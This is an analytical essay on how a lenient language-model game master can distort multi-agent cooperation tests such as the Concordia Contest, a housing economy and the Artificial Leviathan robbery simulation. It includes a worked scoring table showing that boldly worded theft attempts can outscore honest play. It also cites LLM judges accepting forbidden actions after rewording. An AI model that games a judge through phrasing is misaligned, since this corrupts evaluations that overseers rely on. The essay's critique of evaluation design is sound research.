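Whether a generous game master could have affected these results depends on which moves it had to interpret. According to the appendix, agents could attempt anything in unstructured natural language, and the game master determined the effects. *The Concordia Contest*, the announcement from the host machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, also describes agents writing free-form text about what they intend to do or say. But Concordia also lets an experimenter ask an agent for a number or a choice from a list, and Smith and colleagues don't specify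 for each scenario where the contest did this.

In the Reality Show environment, contestants discuss strategy and then commit to decisions in small games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. In the labour dispute, workers either strike or keep working. If agents made those final decisions by picking from a list, the game master could have distorted the conversations but not the decisions themselves. The contest's code is public, so anyone can check how the agents chose.

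The game master's errors could also have affected the scores. According to the appendix, each environment had a reward model, based on a language model, that gave agents numerical scores for the outcomes the game master generated. (Elsewhere, the paper describes a score based on the share of agents who play cooperative strategies. The two accounts are compatible if the reward model was assessing that share.) If the game master wrongly wrote that two villages had sealed an alliance, a reward model scoring that event would have had no evidence that it was false.

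Smith and colleagues didn't measure how lenient the game master was, and their other results are only weak evidence of it. In their statistical model, a scenario that called for persuasion lowered the average agent's expected score by between 10 and 20 percentage points. If the game master had routinely let attempts at persuasion succeed, these scenarios should have been easy. But haggling was the only one of the five environments without the persuasion label, so the estimate may partly reflect how easy it was to haggle over fruit. With eight labels and only five environments, the effect of any one label is hard to separate from the others.

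The printed excerpts do include an agent who fails to persuade. A fruit buyer named Ivy Mossheart politely offers three coins and seven pence and insists that the price is fair to both sides, but she never gets a deal, so refusal was possible in that scenario. Still, a few excerpts can't establish why persuasion distinguished the best agents. They may have been better at convincing other agents, which is the social skill the organisers wanted to find, or they may have described their attempts in ways that the game master tended to accept.

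### The same economy with and without a game master

One way to look for the game master's influence is to build the same economy twice, once with rules in code and once with a language-model game master. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) comes close to this. Six agents gather or trade wood, stone and iron, build and sell houses, and sell their building skills to less able neighbours. The coded version extends the AI-Economist, a simulation in which agents learn by trial and error which actions earn the most (reinforcement learning). Its code prevents agents from bidding coins or offering materials they don't have. The other version runs in Concordia, where a component of the game master tracks inventories, houses, skills, votes and taxes.

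Dizaji compared three kinds of government: one let each agent decide how to invest its own taxes, one followed the agents' vote, and one decided alone. In the coded economy, agents under the voting government built the most houses relative to how many houses and skills they traded. In Concordia, the voting government never ranked first. When the game master's aim was equality, agents seemed to build the most and trade the most skills under the government that decided alone. When its aim was productivity, they seemed to build the most and trade the most houses and skills under the government that let them decide for themselves.

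These results don't show that lenient rulings caused the difference. Dizaji presents the project as exploratory, ran each setting once, measured ratios in one version and amounts in the other, and gave the two governments different goals. The agents also had little in common, since those in the AI-Economist spent 5,000 episodes learning which actions were rewarded. Dizaji mentions one incident of hallucination in Concordia but doesn't report how many attempts the game master accepted or refused.

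In the Concordia version, the game master was also the tax authority, and Dizaji told it to pursue either equality or productivity. The productivity goal gave it a reason to approve one more house. Nobody checked whether it did, but experimenters who give a game master its own goal should expect that goal to influence its rulings.

### Robbery settled by a formula

In Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, language-model agents rob each other under rules that no narrator can bend. Nine agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, each start with 2 units of food and 10 of land and eat 1 unit of food a day. Every day they can farm, trade, rob or donate. An agent that receives a trade offer can accept or reject it. An agent that faces a robbery can resist or concede. If it resists, the chance that robber $A$ beats target $B$ is

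$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{strength}_A - \text{strength}_B)}}$$

Equally strong agents each win half the time. Dai and colleagues drew strengths from a narrow range, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so in about 95% of pairs even the stronger agent's chance of winning is below 64%. This makes $s$ close to one half for nearly everyone when the target resists, and 1 when the target concedes. The payoffs differ from those of the trading game, so its thresholds don't apply here, but a reader can see exactly how likely a robbery is to work. The system also adds each robbery to the memories of everyone involved, so the victim always knows about it.

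The researchers wanted to know whether the agents would move from a war of all against all to obedience under one ruler, as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described. When an agent concedes to a robber, the two enter a lasting contract. The robber becomes the target's superior, is supposed to protect it, and can rob it again without resistance. In all four baseline runs, all the other agents eventually submitted to a single agent. Across 85 runs with various settings, robberies fell from 39% of actions before that point to 4% afterwards, while farming rose from 48% to 74% and trade offers from 13% to 23%.

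The rules let agents refuse trade offers, and they refused most of them. Accepted trades made up 4.4% of all actions before the agents had a common ruler and 6.8% afterwards. By these averages, targets accepted about a third of offers in the first period and 30% in the second. A narrator that wrote up every offer as a completed sale would have produced roughly three times as much trade and made the society look far more cooperative than its members were.

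Dai and colleagues also come closest to showing how success affects later theft. Robbers robbed again sooner after a target conceded than after one resisted, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that agents respond to feedback. This fits the worry that a lenient referee encourages stealing, but the comparison did not test leniency. A target that concedes becomes a subordinate who can't resist the next time, so robbing again is easier. Agents with weak neighbours may also meet less resistance and rob more often for that reason alone.

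In some runs the researchers changed how much agents differed in strength. This made individual fights more or less one-sided, but it couldn't make robbery more successful overall, because the formula raises one fighter's chance of winning only by lowering the other's. None of these studies varied a referee's leniency while measuring cooperation, and possibly no published experiment has. The claim that leniency spoils tests of cooperation therefore rests mainly on arithmetic like the trading game's and on evidence that lenient rulings occur.

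### The same referee for everyone

Defenders of a lenient game master can reply that a contest only has to compare agents with each other, and that a football match stays fair when the referee ignores minor fouls by both teams.

The reply is right that equal leniency is fair, but it can still reverse a ranking if it makes dishonesty more profitable than honesty. In the trading game, the difference between two agents' scores is $(4s-2)$ times the difference between their rates of theft. As $s$ rises towards 0.5, the gap in scores shrinks, so honest and dishonest agents become harder to tell apart. Beyond 0.5, the agent that steals more scores higher, so a test meant to reward cooperation ranks it above the more honest agent, even though both played by the same rules.

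It also has to be equal in practice, and a referee that reads free text may respond to how boldly an agent phrases an attempt. Consider three agents that meet only honest partners. One never steals. The other two steal in a quarter of their dealings. One of these two writes that it pockets the purse before anybody can react, and the other writes that it tries to take the purse if nobody is looking.

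| Agent | Score if $s = 0.3$ for everyone | Score if $s = 0.7$ for everyone | Score if $s = 0.7$ for bold wording and 0.3 for tentative wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Bold thief | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Tentative thief | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

In the last column, two agents equally willing to steal finish first and last, with the honest agent between them. An organiser might conclude that the tentative thief is the least capable and the bold one the most socially skilled. The gap between 0.3 and 0.7 is invented, but rewording alone did lead CriticaLLM's judges to accept more forbidden actions, so some gap is likely whenever a model judges an action by the agent's own description of it.

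The Concordia Contest made differences in wording more important by requiring every team to use the same model. Teams could compete only through the code around it, which controlled what the model remembered and which questions it considered before acting. Smith and colleagues print the teams' descriptions of their agents. One agent tried to manipulate its opponents' reasoning by repeating and altering what they had said they would do. Another always looked for the option that reduced risk. Agents this different probably also differ in how confidently they describe what they attempt, but nobody has compared their wording with the rulings they received.

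Rewriting every attempt in the same neutral form before the game master sees it, as Bicking's game does, should narrow the gap. But it can't help organisers compare scores from runs with different game masters. If one laboratory uses a game master that accepts 30% of thefts and another uses one that accepts 70%, an agent that steals in a quarter of its dealings scores 2.8 in the first and 3.2 in the second, though it behaves the same way in both.
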